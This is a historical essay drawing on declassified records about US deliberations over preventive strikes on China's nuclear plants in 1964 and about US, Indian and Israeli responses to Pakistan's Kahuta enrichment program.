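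American bombers could put the known plants out of action without nuclear weapons, but destroying them so thoroughly that China had to start from scratch would probably take a "relatively heavy" raid. Taiwan's air force did not have the bombers for the job, and if Washington supplied them, the American role would be obvious. No agents were in place to sabotage the plants. That left parachuting Nationalist saboteurs into China, an idea the CIA had been studying since the autumn. Johnson reported that a team of a hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and damage key equipment "before itself being destroyed". He noted that Nationalist landing teams already went on missions that almost nobody survived.

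A raid on one plant would lead China to guard the others more heavily, so the teams would have to attack all of them at once. The Americans might not learn whether a raid had worked, because China could say nothing and make superficial repairs, and then aerial photographs would not show whether a reactor was still running.

Johnson estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation "for a few years perhaps four to five" at best. He did not show how he reached this figure, but the history of Lanzhou makes it plausible. Construction there began in 1958, with Soviet help at first, and the plant produced its first weapon-grade uranium between five and six years later. A replacement would have benefited from Chinese experience but not from Soviet equipment.

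In a June 1964 memorandum, which Burr and Richelson summarize, Johnson predicted that after an attack China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defenses. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. For a more lasting effect, the attackers would have to destroy the research laboratories and probably kill the scientists and engineers. Laboratories look like other buildings from the air, and Johnson thought such an attack would be even harder to justify. He had few ideas about how to use the delay an attack would bring. Washington could try to strengthen the noncommunist countries of Asia or put China on the defensive in disarmament talks, but neither would stop China from trying again.

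The delay might also be much shorter, because the attackers could miss a facility. American intelligence knew of two production sites, Baotou and Lanzhou, and suspected that two other areas contained plutonium facilities. Johnson asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China went on making bombs after an attack. The United States would have suffered the full political damage of attacking and still faced a nuclear China, which would also have a new grievance against it.

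Johnson did not expect China to respond to a conventional raid with nuclear weapons, even if it had a few. It might bomb Taiwan instead, and the United States would then have to choose between widening the war and not responding to an attack on an ally. China might also attack an Indian reactor if the raid came during a conflict with India. Johnson thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to fight over a conventional raid confined to the nuclear plants, but just as unlikely to say so beforehand.

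Johnson examined two possible justifications for an open attack. One was a set of treaties denying any further country the right to build nuclear weapons. France would probably stay out, as it had from the test ban, and the Soviet Union would then refuse as well. By the time such treaties existed, China would probably have tested a bomb and become an accepted nuclear power. Even a treaty that provided for economic sanctions would imply that military ones were not allowed. The other justification was a major Chinese attack on a neighbor, which he considered improbable. Even then, bombing the nuclear plants would not look like part of the neighbor's defense, because they were so far inland.

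An attack would also have been hard to explain, because Washington was telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would have little military value. Johnson expected Beijing to portray an attack as a "racialist" attempt to keep nonwhite countries permanently inferior.

An early attack was better militarily, because once China had a stockpile, the United States would also have to attack airfields and missile sites. But an acceptable justification might come only later, if at all. Johnson concluded that the bomb's significance did not warrant "great political costs or high military risks". He considered covert action the most feasible politically, preferably in response to Chinese aggression. He did see one substantial benefit in an attack, which he described in the June memorandum. It would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps later Japan's.

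McGeorge Bundy was not persuaded. In February he had written on a memo about the subject that he was in favor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* presents the note as support for a strike, but Burr and Richelson point out that Bundy may only have wanted more analysis. On April 20 Bundy and an aide complained that another paper based on Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much". Rusk nevertheless sent the president a short summary of Johnson's conclusions at the end of the month.

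### What the bombs would have hit

Johnson knew that the target list might be incomplete. He did not know that it was wrong about both of the sites on it.

The mistake was reasonable at first. The other nuclear powers had all tested plutonium first, and a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium. In early 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded plant at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium reactor. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (July 1963), an official intelligence estimate, identified the plant as a small air-cooled reactor that could supply one or two crude bombs a year. Britain and France had both begun with reactors of this type, which were relatively simple to build, and much of the design information was public.

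The same analysts considered the building at Lanzhou too small to produce weapon-grade uranium, and they could see only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. If Lanzhou could not make bomb material, the first bomb had to use plutonium, and if Baotou was the only reactor, the date of the first test depended on when it had started up.

By August 1964 the CIA had conflicting evidence about when China could test a bomb. Satellite photographs taken between August 6 and 9 showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, with bunkers and instrument sites around it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), issued on August 26, called it a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But the analysts thought that the reactor at Baotou had started up in late 1963 at the earliest, and that China would need at least eighteen months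 after that to finish a bomb, which ruled out a test before the middle of 1965. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no bomb to test. They considered a hidden second reactor and a foreign supplier, but thought both unlikely. They attributed the mismatch to uneven Chinese planning, citing the "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou as another example, and concluded that the test would probably not come before the end of the year.

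Lanzhou had been making weapon-grade uranium since mid-January. In April the Jiuquan complex, in the northwest, produced the first nuclear components for the bomb. In June, Chinese scientists carried out a full-scale test explosion simulating the bomb. On August 19, a week before the CIA issued its estimate, workers at Jiuquan assembled the test device, including its nuclear core.

The table compares what Washington believed about each site with what Burr and Richelson report it actually did. The last two columns are inferences that assume American bombers destroyed only Baotou and Lanzhou, the two targets on Johnson's list.

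| Site | Washington's view | Actual role | Strike in spring 1964 | Strike in September 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Plutonium reactor, the likely source of the first bomb | Made uranium tetrafluoride, an early step toward enrichment | No plutonium lost; less raw material for later bombs | Same |
| Lanzhou | Unfinished enrichment plant | Making weapon-grade uranium since January | First bomb delayed by years if the raid came early enough | Later bombs delayed by years; first bomb unaffected |
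| Jiuquan | Not on the April list; analysts found its reactor sometime in 1964 | Bomb components and assembly; unfinished plutonium reactor | Missed | Missed, with the test device already assembled |
| Koko Nor (Qinghai) | "Possible nuclear weapons complex" | Probably the weapons design laboratory | Missed | Missed |
| Institute near Beijing | Research reactor | Also made uranium hexafluoride for Lanzhou | Missed | Missed |
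| Lop Nur | Suspected test site, confirmed in August | Test site | Missed | Missed |

A raid on Lanzhou in February would probably have come before China had enough uranium for one bomb, so the first test would have had to wait until China rebuilt the plant. By late April, when Bundy received Johnson's study, China had sent some of the uranium to Jiuquan. It is unclear whether this was enough for a complete bomb, so a raid that month might have been too late to stop the first test.

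Destroying Baotou would have achieved much less. The institute near Beijing had produced ten tons of hexafluoride, the gas that Lanzhou enriched, containing about 47 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant recovers only part of the uranium-235, but the amount recovered could still have been close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires. Lanzhou may therefore have had enough gas for the first bomb without anything further from Baotou.

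This would have mattered most for the sabotage plan. Johnson thought a Nationalist team might conceivably destroy Baotou, but adding Lanzhou would make the operation much harder to manage. In June he was still describing Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", so planners who trusted their intelligence would have had good reason to choose Baotou alone. If they had, up to a hundred men would probably have died wrecking a chemical plant, and China could still have tested its bomb on schedule.

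By September, a raid on the two production sites could no longer have prevented the first bomb. Bombing Lop Nur as well would only have postponed the test. Replacing the test site might have taken about six months, since the tower first appeared in photographs in April and the site was ready by October. Destroying Lanzhou would still have slowed the growth of the arsenal considerably, perhaps by Johnson's four or five years. The delay could have been shorter if the attackers missed the unfinished reactor at Jiuquan, because China might have completed it and made plutonium while rebuilding Lanzhou.

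Several people suspected that the CIA had the date wrong. Albert and Richard Latter, two nuclear advisers, told a senior CIA official that the agency's analysts were mistaken to assume a plutonium bomb. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, knew no more than the CIA about Lanzhou, but he was certain that the Chinese would not have built the tower unless a test was close. According to the National Security Archive, he came to expect one on October 1. He had also read agents' reports that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. On September 11 the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts answered that the weight of American evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless there was a reactor they had not found.

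### The September decision

William Bundy, now an assistant secretary of state, suggested on September 4 that Rusk use a speech to hint at preventive action against the Chinese plants. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would frighten other countries, help China prepare its defenses and give Beijing an excuse for building the bomb.

On September 15 Rusk, McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy met at the State Department and decided that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If the United States found itself in "military hostilities" with China for some other reason, it could consider attacking the nuclear plants. The four men were still interested in acting with the Soviet Union, through a joint warning against testing or even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action", and Rusk was to approach Dobrynin soon.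 They also wanted another U-2 flight over the test site. President Lyndon Johnson approved all of this the same day.

The four advisers probably understood that the test they were allowing would happen soon. In the middle of the month McCone told NATO allies that China would test within sixty days, although his own analysts at the CIA had estimated a later date.

Khrushchev had given them some reason for hope that day. He warned China, in a dispute over the Soviet border in the Far East, that Moscow would defend its territory with every means it had, including "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Whether Rusk raised the bomb with Dobrynin is unknown, but McGeorge Bundy did so on September 25, when he proposed a "private and serious talk" about what to do. Dobrynin spoke freely about the quarrel with China and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted.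 He said it had "no importance against the Soviet Union or against the U.S." and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to his government.

Washington now concentrated on making the test less impressive. Whiting indirectly leaked word of it to CBS News, and on September 29 the State Department announced that an explosion might occur soon. Rusk later said several ambassadors had found this warning very useful in limiting the shock, according to a record the State Department published. The announcement and new satellite information also made the U-2 flight less important, according to a note in Foreign Relations of the United States, the official collection of diplomatic documents.

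On October 15 CIA scientists withdrew their August judgment. They now believed that China could test at any time and predicted a test within six to eight months. They still did not question their assumptions about the reactor at Baotou, except to decide that it might have started up earlier than they had thought.

China exploded the bomb at Lop Nur the next day. American aircraft flying from Japan collected debris from the radioactive cloud, and on October 20 Seaborg told the cabinet that, to his commission's surprise, the bomb contained uranium-235. At first the State Department's intelligence bureau could not explain where the uranium came from, because its analysts did not think Lanzhou had been running long enough and found it hard to imagine the Soviets supplying it. In December a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed that Lanzhou was active. The next official estimate, *Communist China's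 Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), still warned of "serious gaps" in what the United States knew.

Beijing announced that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson issued a calm statement reaffirming American commitments in Asia, and most of the region took the news quietly. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek was badly shaken and demanded an attack on the plants before China could deliver its weapons. Johnson and his advisers offered him reassurance instead.

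### Why the president held back

Lyndon Johnson made his decision seven weeks before the presidential election. He was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, whom he portrayed as reckless, and a war with China would have ruined that campaign. He was certainly thinking about the politics of the bomb, and told a reporter that he could not let Goldwater and China both get it at the same time. Another document in Foreign Relations of the United States records that after the test his advisers agreed he should put off political trips for a few days. But the election does not explain why he refused to attack after he had won it. It also did not stop him from approving an approach to Moscow about joint military action, although he may have expected the Soviets to say no.

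The Soviet refusal explains only part of the decision. Dobrynin's answer to Bundy ended the hope of a joint attack, and Burr and Richelson write that it effectively settled the argument over direct action. But the president had rejected an unprovoked American attack ten days earlier. The earlier Soviet refusals, in 1963, must have influenced him, since an attack without Moscow's consent carried a greater risk of a wider war.

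Johnson's fear of fighting China is a better explanation, because it lasted. He worried that losing South Vietnam would benefit Beijing, but when he escalated the war there in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that might bring China in. Some of his advisers saw the war as a chance to attack China's nuclear plants, but Johnson did not take it. On November 2, 1964, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese bomb was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that heavy bombing of the North might be an occasion to hit the plants too.

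It is unclear how much Robert Johnson's studies contributed to the decision. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits them in its title, but the article claims only that they may have helped prevent an attack. The copy of the April study in the presidential library has no markings showing that the president or Bundy read it. The president did receive the summary, however, and Rusk, who attended the September meeting, had praised the earlier study. Like Johnson's advice, the decision ruled out an unprovoked attack but left open possible action against the plants in a war that China had started. This resemblance suggests influence, though cautious officials could have reached the same position on their own.

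The studies gave President Lyndon Johnson a reason to think he could live with a Chinese bomb. He probably did not need them to make him afraid of a war with China. Kennedy had called a Chinese bomb intolerable, and anyone who believed that might have accepted a considerable risk of war to prevent it. Robert Johnson had made the bomb look like a political nuisance, and preventing a nuisance was plainly not worth that risk.

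### Rathjens's rebuttal and the Gilpatric committee

The test revived the question of force for a few months. The president appointed a committee of former senior officials, led by Roswell Gilpatric, who had been deputy secretary of defense, to recommend ways of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official on the committee's staff, thought the government had accepted Robert Johnson's conclusions too easily.

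Johnson had argued that China would remain far weaker than the United States for a very long time. Rathjens (1964), in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, dated December 14, replied that this missed "a major feature of the nuclear age", which was that a fairly small investment in weapons could destroy enormous resources. A country could be much weaker than the United States and still have enough bombs to do damage that Americans would find unacceptable, and sooner or later relatively weak countries would reach that point. He thought China was probably more than ten years away from it, and most official estimates unfortunately looked no further ahead than that.

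He added that the United States would be more vulnerable than China in some respects, because Americans would probably care more about losing their two or three largest cities than China would about losing its own. A Chinese force might also deter the United States from using tactical nuclear weapons in Asia, though he conceded that political constraints already made their use unlikely. His main objection was that the April study gave no weight to the possibility that destroying the Chinese program would discourage other countries from starting their own. Judging from the reactions to the October test, he also thought Johnson had underestimated the test's political effects. He thought that direct action, or at least talks with Moscow about it, might be worth reconsidering.

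Rathjens was right about the time horizon. Johnson had acknowledged that predictions beyond five or ten years were hazardous, yet his conclusion depended on China remaining weak and cautious for longer than that. The Pentagon's international security office took a similar but more extreme view. In an October 1964 paper that Burr describes, it warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill a hundred million Americans.

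But Rathjens listed the expected delay of four or five years without disputing it, and the delay is a serious problem for his case. If the real danger was more than ten years away, one attack would have postponed it to about fifteen. To prevent China from ever being able to strike American cities, the United States would have had to keep bombing.

His point about other countries is harder to dismiss, because a delay of four or five years could have mattered there. India might have put off its own decision while China rebuilt, and Washington might have had time to negotiate a treaty. Johnson had recognized this benefit in his June memorandum, though not in the study that Rathjens was criticizing. But the benefit was probably limited. In an estimate completed days after the test, which the History and Public Policy Program has published, American analysts named India as the only new country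 likely to build nuclear weapons in the following decade. An attack on China might also have led other governments to hide their programs better, or convinced them that they needed a bomb for protection.

By December, China had tested a nuclear device and was still enriching uranium. The Americans finally knew which plant to bomb, but they could no longer be sure that bombing it would leave China without weapons.

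According to Burr and Richelson, Gilpatric was interested in "rollback", an attempt to take away China's new nuclear capability, but other committee members opposed it. The committee considered force as part of a radical package that also included a blockade of France's nuclear test sites in the Pacific, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a large withdrawal of American tactical nuclear weapons from Europe. It recommended none of the attacks. In its report of January 21, 1965, the committee called the spread of nuclear weapons a "grave threat", urged an international treaty against it, and advised the government to reexamine its China policy and draw Beijing into arms control.

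William Foster, who had talked in 1963 about an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants, was now promoting a nonproliferation agreement at the United Nations. The president was slower to commit himself. The report raised awkward questions about the MLF, which the State Department still supported. Rusk, who was not convinced that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons should come first, encouraged secret studies of a "weapons bank" from which India and perhaps other countries could draw American bombs in a confrontation with China.

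## The United States and Kahuta, 1978–85: pressure, rumors of sabotage and the Afghan war

American analysts had named India in 1964 as the country most likely to follow China in building nuclear weapons, and India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Pakistan had already started its own program. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had made clear in 1965 that if India built nuclear weapons, Pakistan would too, and soon after India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war, he secretly decided as president to seek them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* rejects the later Pakistani claim that the program began with India's test.

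Bhutto first sought plutonium, opening negotiations with France in 1973 for a reprocessing plant. The two countries signed a contract in March 1976. The uranium route began with A. Q. Khan, who worked at Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. In 1974 he was caught reading secret documents without permission, but he left the country without trouble in 1975, taking stolen lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints of the plant. Don Oberdorfer reported this in the Washington Post four years later, in an article that accompanies the CIA's *Staff Meeting Minutes of 27 August 1979* (1979). His sources thought that Khan had persuaded Bhutto to try centrifuges, and that Pakistan had diverted money from the French project to pay for them.

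Khan's buyers exploited a gap in the export rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main nuclear exporters, had agreed to control complete plants and equipment made specially for nuclear use. The Pakistanis instead bought industrial components piece by piece, many of them through an office near Bonn. Inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that drives a centrifuge, were among the most important. A British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric had shipped 31 inverter systems and was working on 100 more when Britain tightened its controls in October 1978. Pakistani engineers soon learned to make their own. By the summer of 1979, according to Oberdorfer, the effort had cost somewhat less than $100 million. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* quotes a letter of June 1978 in which Khan reported that a centrifuge had given "the right product" for the first time.

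### How Washington found out

American analysts were looking for plutonium, as they had been in China. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified papers, traces this mistake through several years of intelligence reports. In 1974 analysts accepted that a country might build centrifuges in secret. They thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States would get no sign of it, but did not discuss what would happen if the sign came too late.

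In late March 1978, a British diplomat told the State Department that Pakistan had placed a suspicious order for inverters. "We didn't even know what an inverter was," an American official said later. The CIA's study of the Pakistani program, completed on April 26, dealt only with plutonium. The agency's analysts concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away," and that the chances of any explosive program would drop sharply if France backed out of the reprocessing contract.

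The Carter administration had quietly stopped development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 because of the French plant. France backed out in the summer of 1978, and on October 2 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Pakistani foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that aid could resume. Pakistan was already pursuing another route to a bomb. On October 6, Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told Senator John Glenn of "indications" that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges. Some of those involved told Oberdorfer that they had known about the risk and wanted the aid as bargaining leverage.

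By January 1979 American officials knew much more about the program. In a memorandum titled *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, assistant secretaries of state Saunders and Pickering (1979) reported that Pakistan planned to install 7,000 centrifuges and had begun constructing the buildings. They expected the first thousand machines to take at least two years to start running. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb would probably take at least two years more. Most of this intelligence came from other governments, so the Americans could not easily use it in public. Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, names France and Britain as the crucial sources. He writes that Washington learned first of the purchases, then of the plant at Kahuta, and eventually of Khan's role.

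On January 24 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. By his own later account, Hummel showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the charge "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to inspect any place in the country, but his foreign ministry then refused to let them in. In June Robert Gallucci, a State Department specialist, drove to the site and took a few photographs before guards challenged him and he told them he was on a picnic. Later that month the French ambassador and an aide drove past the site, and Pakistani security men followed and severely beat them.

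### Export controls and the aid cutoff

The declassified papers show that diplomats and lawyers entirely conducted the energetic campaign against Kahuta. In November 1978 Britain asked other exporting countries to stop selling inverters, and the United States asked twelve governments to deny Pakistan sensitive technology, especially for finishing the French reprocessing plant. The American request was the first of about 300 such approaches in three years, according to the National Security Archive (2011). Most governments agreed to help. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted a bomb and worried about headlines about a German-American "nuclear boycott". He was confident in his country's export controls, although Khan's network had already made significant purchases in West Germany.

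In January 1979, American intelligence judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work. Nobody expected the controls to stop the program; they were meant to delay the plant and make it more expensive.

The law required an aid cutoff, which the administration tried to postpone. The Symington Amendment prohibited economic and military aid to a country that imported enrichment equipment after August 4, 1977, without international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for the material. Because Khan had bought parts, many with ordinary industrial uses, a lawyer could argue that Pakistan had built the plant itself. Saunders and Pickering considered that argument and found it too narrow given the law's purpose. But they also thought a cutoff would increase Pakistan's isolation and insecurity, which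 were its main reasons for wanting the bomb. In March the State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation, and on April 6 the administration announced that it had suspended aid. Pakistan lost about $40 million a year in development aid, along with military training. The State Department's *Contingency Press Guidance* (1979) advised diplomats to say that a Pakistani explosion was "a matter of some years" away.

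Officials also considered incentives. Saunders and Pickering proposed $290 million in military and economic aid, but their colleagues thought Congress would never fund a country that was so plainly building a bomb. Hummel believed that only a guarantee against India would address Pakistan's real fear. After the cutoff, he offered to resume aid if Pakistan limited enrichment to a research scale and accepted safeguards on reprocessing. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, rejected a formal agreement for India and Pakistan to renounce nuclear weapons. Gerard Smith, Carter's special envoy for nonproliferation, wanted to mobilize world opinion against Pakistan, but the senior officials who considered this preferred to keep a low profile.

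An interagency group had warned in March that the prospects for any of these approaches were "poor". Notes from Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher's visit to Pakistan that month suggest why. Christopher asked Thomas Thornton, a White House aide, whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and Thornton answered, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

### The reports of covert action

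By June the policy had reached what Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, called an "impasse". He asked for a complete rethink and put Smith in charge. Smith's task force included intelligence and military officials as well as diplomats, and was due to propose options in September.

In August the New York Times reported that Washington had contemplated preemptive plans against the Pakistani program. Islamabad reacted angrily, according to the National Security Archive. When Oberdorfer asked officials about this a few weeks later, they "tacitly" acknowledged that covert American action to disable Kahuta had been among the many ideas raised early in the search for options, but said it had been dismissed "without serious consideration". This is the most specific account of the idea, but it comes from unnamed officials who had good reason to play it down after the Pakistani protest.

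The CIA's senior staff discussed Oberdorfer's article on the morning it appeared. One of them said that it posed "no problem for us", and Frank Carlucci, the deputy director, called Oberdorfer one of the more responsible journalists. The first remark is weak evidence that the idea never became a plan, because officials hiding a real plan would have been just as pleased with a story that said there was none.

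Zia publicly denied that Pakistan planned to build a bomb and complained of intense American pressure. According to a 1979 report in the newspaper Press, *Zia denies that Pakistan plans nuclear weapon*, American diplomats had told him that Washington was singling out Pakistan because it had no nuclear capability yet.

On September 14 a presidential advisory committee on arms control met to hear about the hardest proliferation cases. Its members included McGeorge Bundy, who had dealt with the same problem in China. Charles Van Doren, an official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, briefed them on Pakistan and mentioned that Israel was apparently considering military action. Two summaries of the record describe his next point differently. In the National Security Archive's version, he said that Washington had no "preemptive plans" under "active consideration". According to Rediff, an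 Indian news site, he said that the United States had not discussed "preemption plans" with Israel. Neither version rules out that someone had suggested an attack and been turned down. Van Doren admitted that "most of us are scratching our heads" about what to do.

The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan’s Lead Role in Pakistani “Shopping Expeditions”* (2021) reports that American officials discussed the "brutal" possibility that "some other country" might destroy the Pakistani plants.

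The evidence on Kahuta shows only discussion, and nothing like the 1963 planning against China has come to light. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Mini-Policy Review Committee Meeting* records a January 1979 meeting, attended by representatives of the Joint Chiefs and the CIA, at which the group endorsed diplomatic measures. However, most of the released papers come from the State Department, where a sabotage plan would have left few traces, and censors have removed passages from several of the others. A secret proposal may therefore have gone further than these files show.

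But Burr finds that by mid-1979 Washington was settling on a policy of a tough response only to a nuclear test. That would have made little sense for a government preparing to bomb or sabotage the enrichment plant at Kahuta, because the plant would already have produced the material for a bomb by the time Pakistan was ready to test.

No released document explains why officials dismissed covert action, but the most likely reason is that they wanted to keep Pakistan as a friend. The shah of Iran had just fallen, communists had seized power in Afghanistan in April 1978, and the State Department feared that Pakistan might break up or turn radical. It regarded Zia's government as "moderate" in an unstable region. Officials who hesitated to withhold $40 million in aid were unlikely to approve destroying the country's most important secret installation. All this was true months before the Soviet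 army entered Afghanistan, so the Afghan war cannot explain why the United States first decided against force.

### The Soviet invasion

Relations reached their lowest point shortly before they improved. In October Vance and Smith warned Shahi against a nuclear test, and Smith told him that Pakistan was "entering the valley of death" because India could destroy it. Shahi replied that having a nuclear capability was valuable whether or not anyone used it. Smith then toured Western Europe and found little support for a harder line. On November 21 a crowd burned the American embassy in Islamabad after a false rumor that Washington was behind an attack on the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Two Americans and two Pakistani employees died. Thornton thought American relations with Pakistan were as bad as with any country except perhaps Albania or North Korea.

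The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and the supplies had to pass through Pakistan. Carter offered Zia $400 million in aid. Zia dismissed the offer as "peanuts" and wanted more money and a guarantee against an Indian attack. The White House also sought a broad waiver of the nuclear sanctions that would last as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. Congress granted one only after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and American aid then rose steeply.

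Washington kept trying to block Khan's purchases, but it had given up its strongest means of pressure. In April 1980 the CIA reported that Pakistani officials believed the United States was "reconciled" to their getting nuclear weapons. Work at Kahuta was moving quickly, and Pakistan was strengthening the site's defenses against air attack.

American intelligence on Pakistan's nuclear program remained worrying after the aid began. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* cites a State Department estimate from early summer 1981 that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device. Pakistan still lacked the fissile material, which analysts did not expect Kahuta to supply before 1983. According to the Wilson Center, senior Reagan officials protected the aid by obscuring Pakistan's nuclear activities.

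### Reagan's five percent limit

In 1982 Reagan warned Zia that he would cut off aid if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a nuclear device. Enriching uranium to weapon grade was not yet one of them. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) covers the debate over whether to add it.

In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. U.S. officials began a policy review and saw a "stark choice" between accepting the Pakistani program and ending the security relationship. They thought either would be a serious defeat, and that Pakistan might get the bomb even if the United States ended the relationship.

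Zia had already promised the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above five percent, a level suited to reactor fuel, and this seemed to offer a way out. Washington wanted the promise in writing. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also wanted Reagan to state that aid would end if Pakistan went higher. He warned that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect continued support while he stockpiled bomb material, when Congress would stop the aid. The Pentagon preferred to speak only of the "gravest impact".

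In his letter of September 12, Reagan thanked Zia for the assurance and wrote that enrichment above five percent would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as the acts he had warned about in 1982. Zia could infer a threat to the aid, but Reagan did not state one. The talking points for Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, mentioned no penalties and promised full commitment to the "common effort" in Afghanistan.

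Those talking points also included a warning that India would probably attack the program at some point, and an offer that the United States would be ready to "discourage or help deter such action" if Pakistan moved toward safeguards, which meant inspections. It is not known whether Hinton made the offer. Five years earlier, American officials had talked about disabling Kahuta themselves.

Even if Pakistan had kept to the five percent limit, it could have built up most of what it needed to make a bomb quickly. Most of the effort in enrichment goes into the first few percent, because the plant has to process so much natural uranium to get there. Of the roughly 190 separative work units needed for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, about 150 go into reaching five percent, assuming the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Starting with about 300 kilograms of uranium at five percent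 instead of natural uranium, Kahuta could have made a year's output of bomb material in less than three months, plus the time to rearrange the cascades.

Zia replied on November 7 in a letter congratulating Reagan on his reelection. He wrote that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and would not produce weapon-grade uranium. He did not mention the five percent limit, and he expressed "misgivings" about one-sided gestures, since India had refused mutual inspections. Reagan's staff found the letter disappointing and wanted a verifiable limit, but the two governments had no agreed way to check one.

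Pakistan may already have broken the limit. In July 1984 the CIA's best technical estimate was that Pakistan needed at least two more years to produce a significant amount of bomb material. But the National Security Archive cites a later account by David Albright, a nuclear proliferation specialist, that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983. Albright writes that in the next two years Pakistan carried out "cold" tests of a device to see whether the components worked.

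State and Defense Department officials considered withholding Sidewinder missiles for Pakistan's F-16s to show displeasure with Zia's answer. But Burr reads the department's planning for air defense missiles as a sign that Washington would not interrupt military aid. Vaid pleaded guilty in a plea bargain, and the United States deported him.

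## Reported Indian and Israeli plans to bomb Kahuta

A Pakistani bomb would threaten India directly, so India had more reason than the United States to attack Kahuta. Neither India nor Israel has officially confirmed planning an attack, so the history has to come from American intelligence papers, newspaper reports and recollections. The American papers were written at the time, but by analysts who were often guessing at Indian intentions. Most of the detail about an Israeli role comes from books and interviews that appeared decades later.

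### Desai's threat and the air force study

In the spring of 1979, while the United States was trying unsuccessfully to get India and Pakistan to renounce nuclear weapons together, Indian Prime Minister Morarji Desai said that if Pakistan exploded a bomb or was ready to test one, he would act at once "to smash it". The remark appears in American records published by the National Security Archive (2010), so there is little doubt that he made it. But he threatened to act only once Pakistan had a bomb, and he had an interest in alarming the Americans, who might then press Pakistan harder. His government fell that July.

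The first known military planning came two years later, in June 1981, when the Indian air force briefly studied an attack on Kahuta after receiving Jaguar strike aircraft. It concluded that India could "attack and neutralise" the plant but feared that this would start a full-blown war. W. P. S. Sidhu, a security scholar, first reported the study in 1996, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*.

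Sidhu was writing fifteen years later, but American intelligence from the same summer supports him. In September 1981 the CIA (1981) and other agencies completed a special estimate of how India might react to the Pakistani program. They reported that Indian strategists had been looking more closely at military action since June. In July a senior Indian defense official had said that the government had not decided to attack but had contingency plans for a surprise attack late in the year, which India would reportedly use border skirmishes to justify. The analysts noticed that the Indian media were exaggerating border incidents, and thought the government might be keeping this option ready.

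The analysts traced the new urgency to F-16 fighter-bombers. Israel had used them to destroy Iraq's Osiraq reactor on June 7, and days later Washington announced plans to sell the same aircraft to Pakistan. Indian leaders had previously seemed to treat American arms sales and the Pakistani nuclear program as separate problems. Now they worried that if India bombed Kahuta, Pakistan would use F-16s to attack Indian nuclear plants, and that Indian air defenses could not stop them. An attack before the aircraft arrived would carry less of this risk, and the analysts thought the best time for one would be October or November.

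They had no doubt that India could do it. Kahuta was a soft target, because the shock of the explosions would probably make the spinning centrifuges tear themselves apart. The equipment would be so hard to replace that Pakistan probably could not make highly enriched uranium for several years. Pakistan's reprocessing plants had thick concrete shielding and would be harder to destroy, though a first strike would almost certainly stop work there for many months.

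Even so, the agencies expected India to wait. They thought the shock of the Israeli raid would fade, and that Indian officials would then pay more attention to the political damage an attack would do. India was also preparing its own nuclear test, which it planned to carry out about a week after Pakistan's. It had begun digging the shaft in the Thar Desert in February 1981. Over the next one to two years, according to the estimate, India would probably let Pakistan test and then answer with a more impressive explosion. India would face a harder choice if Pakistan started stockpiling bomb material.

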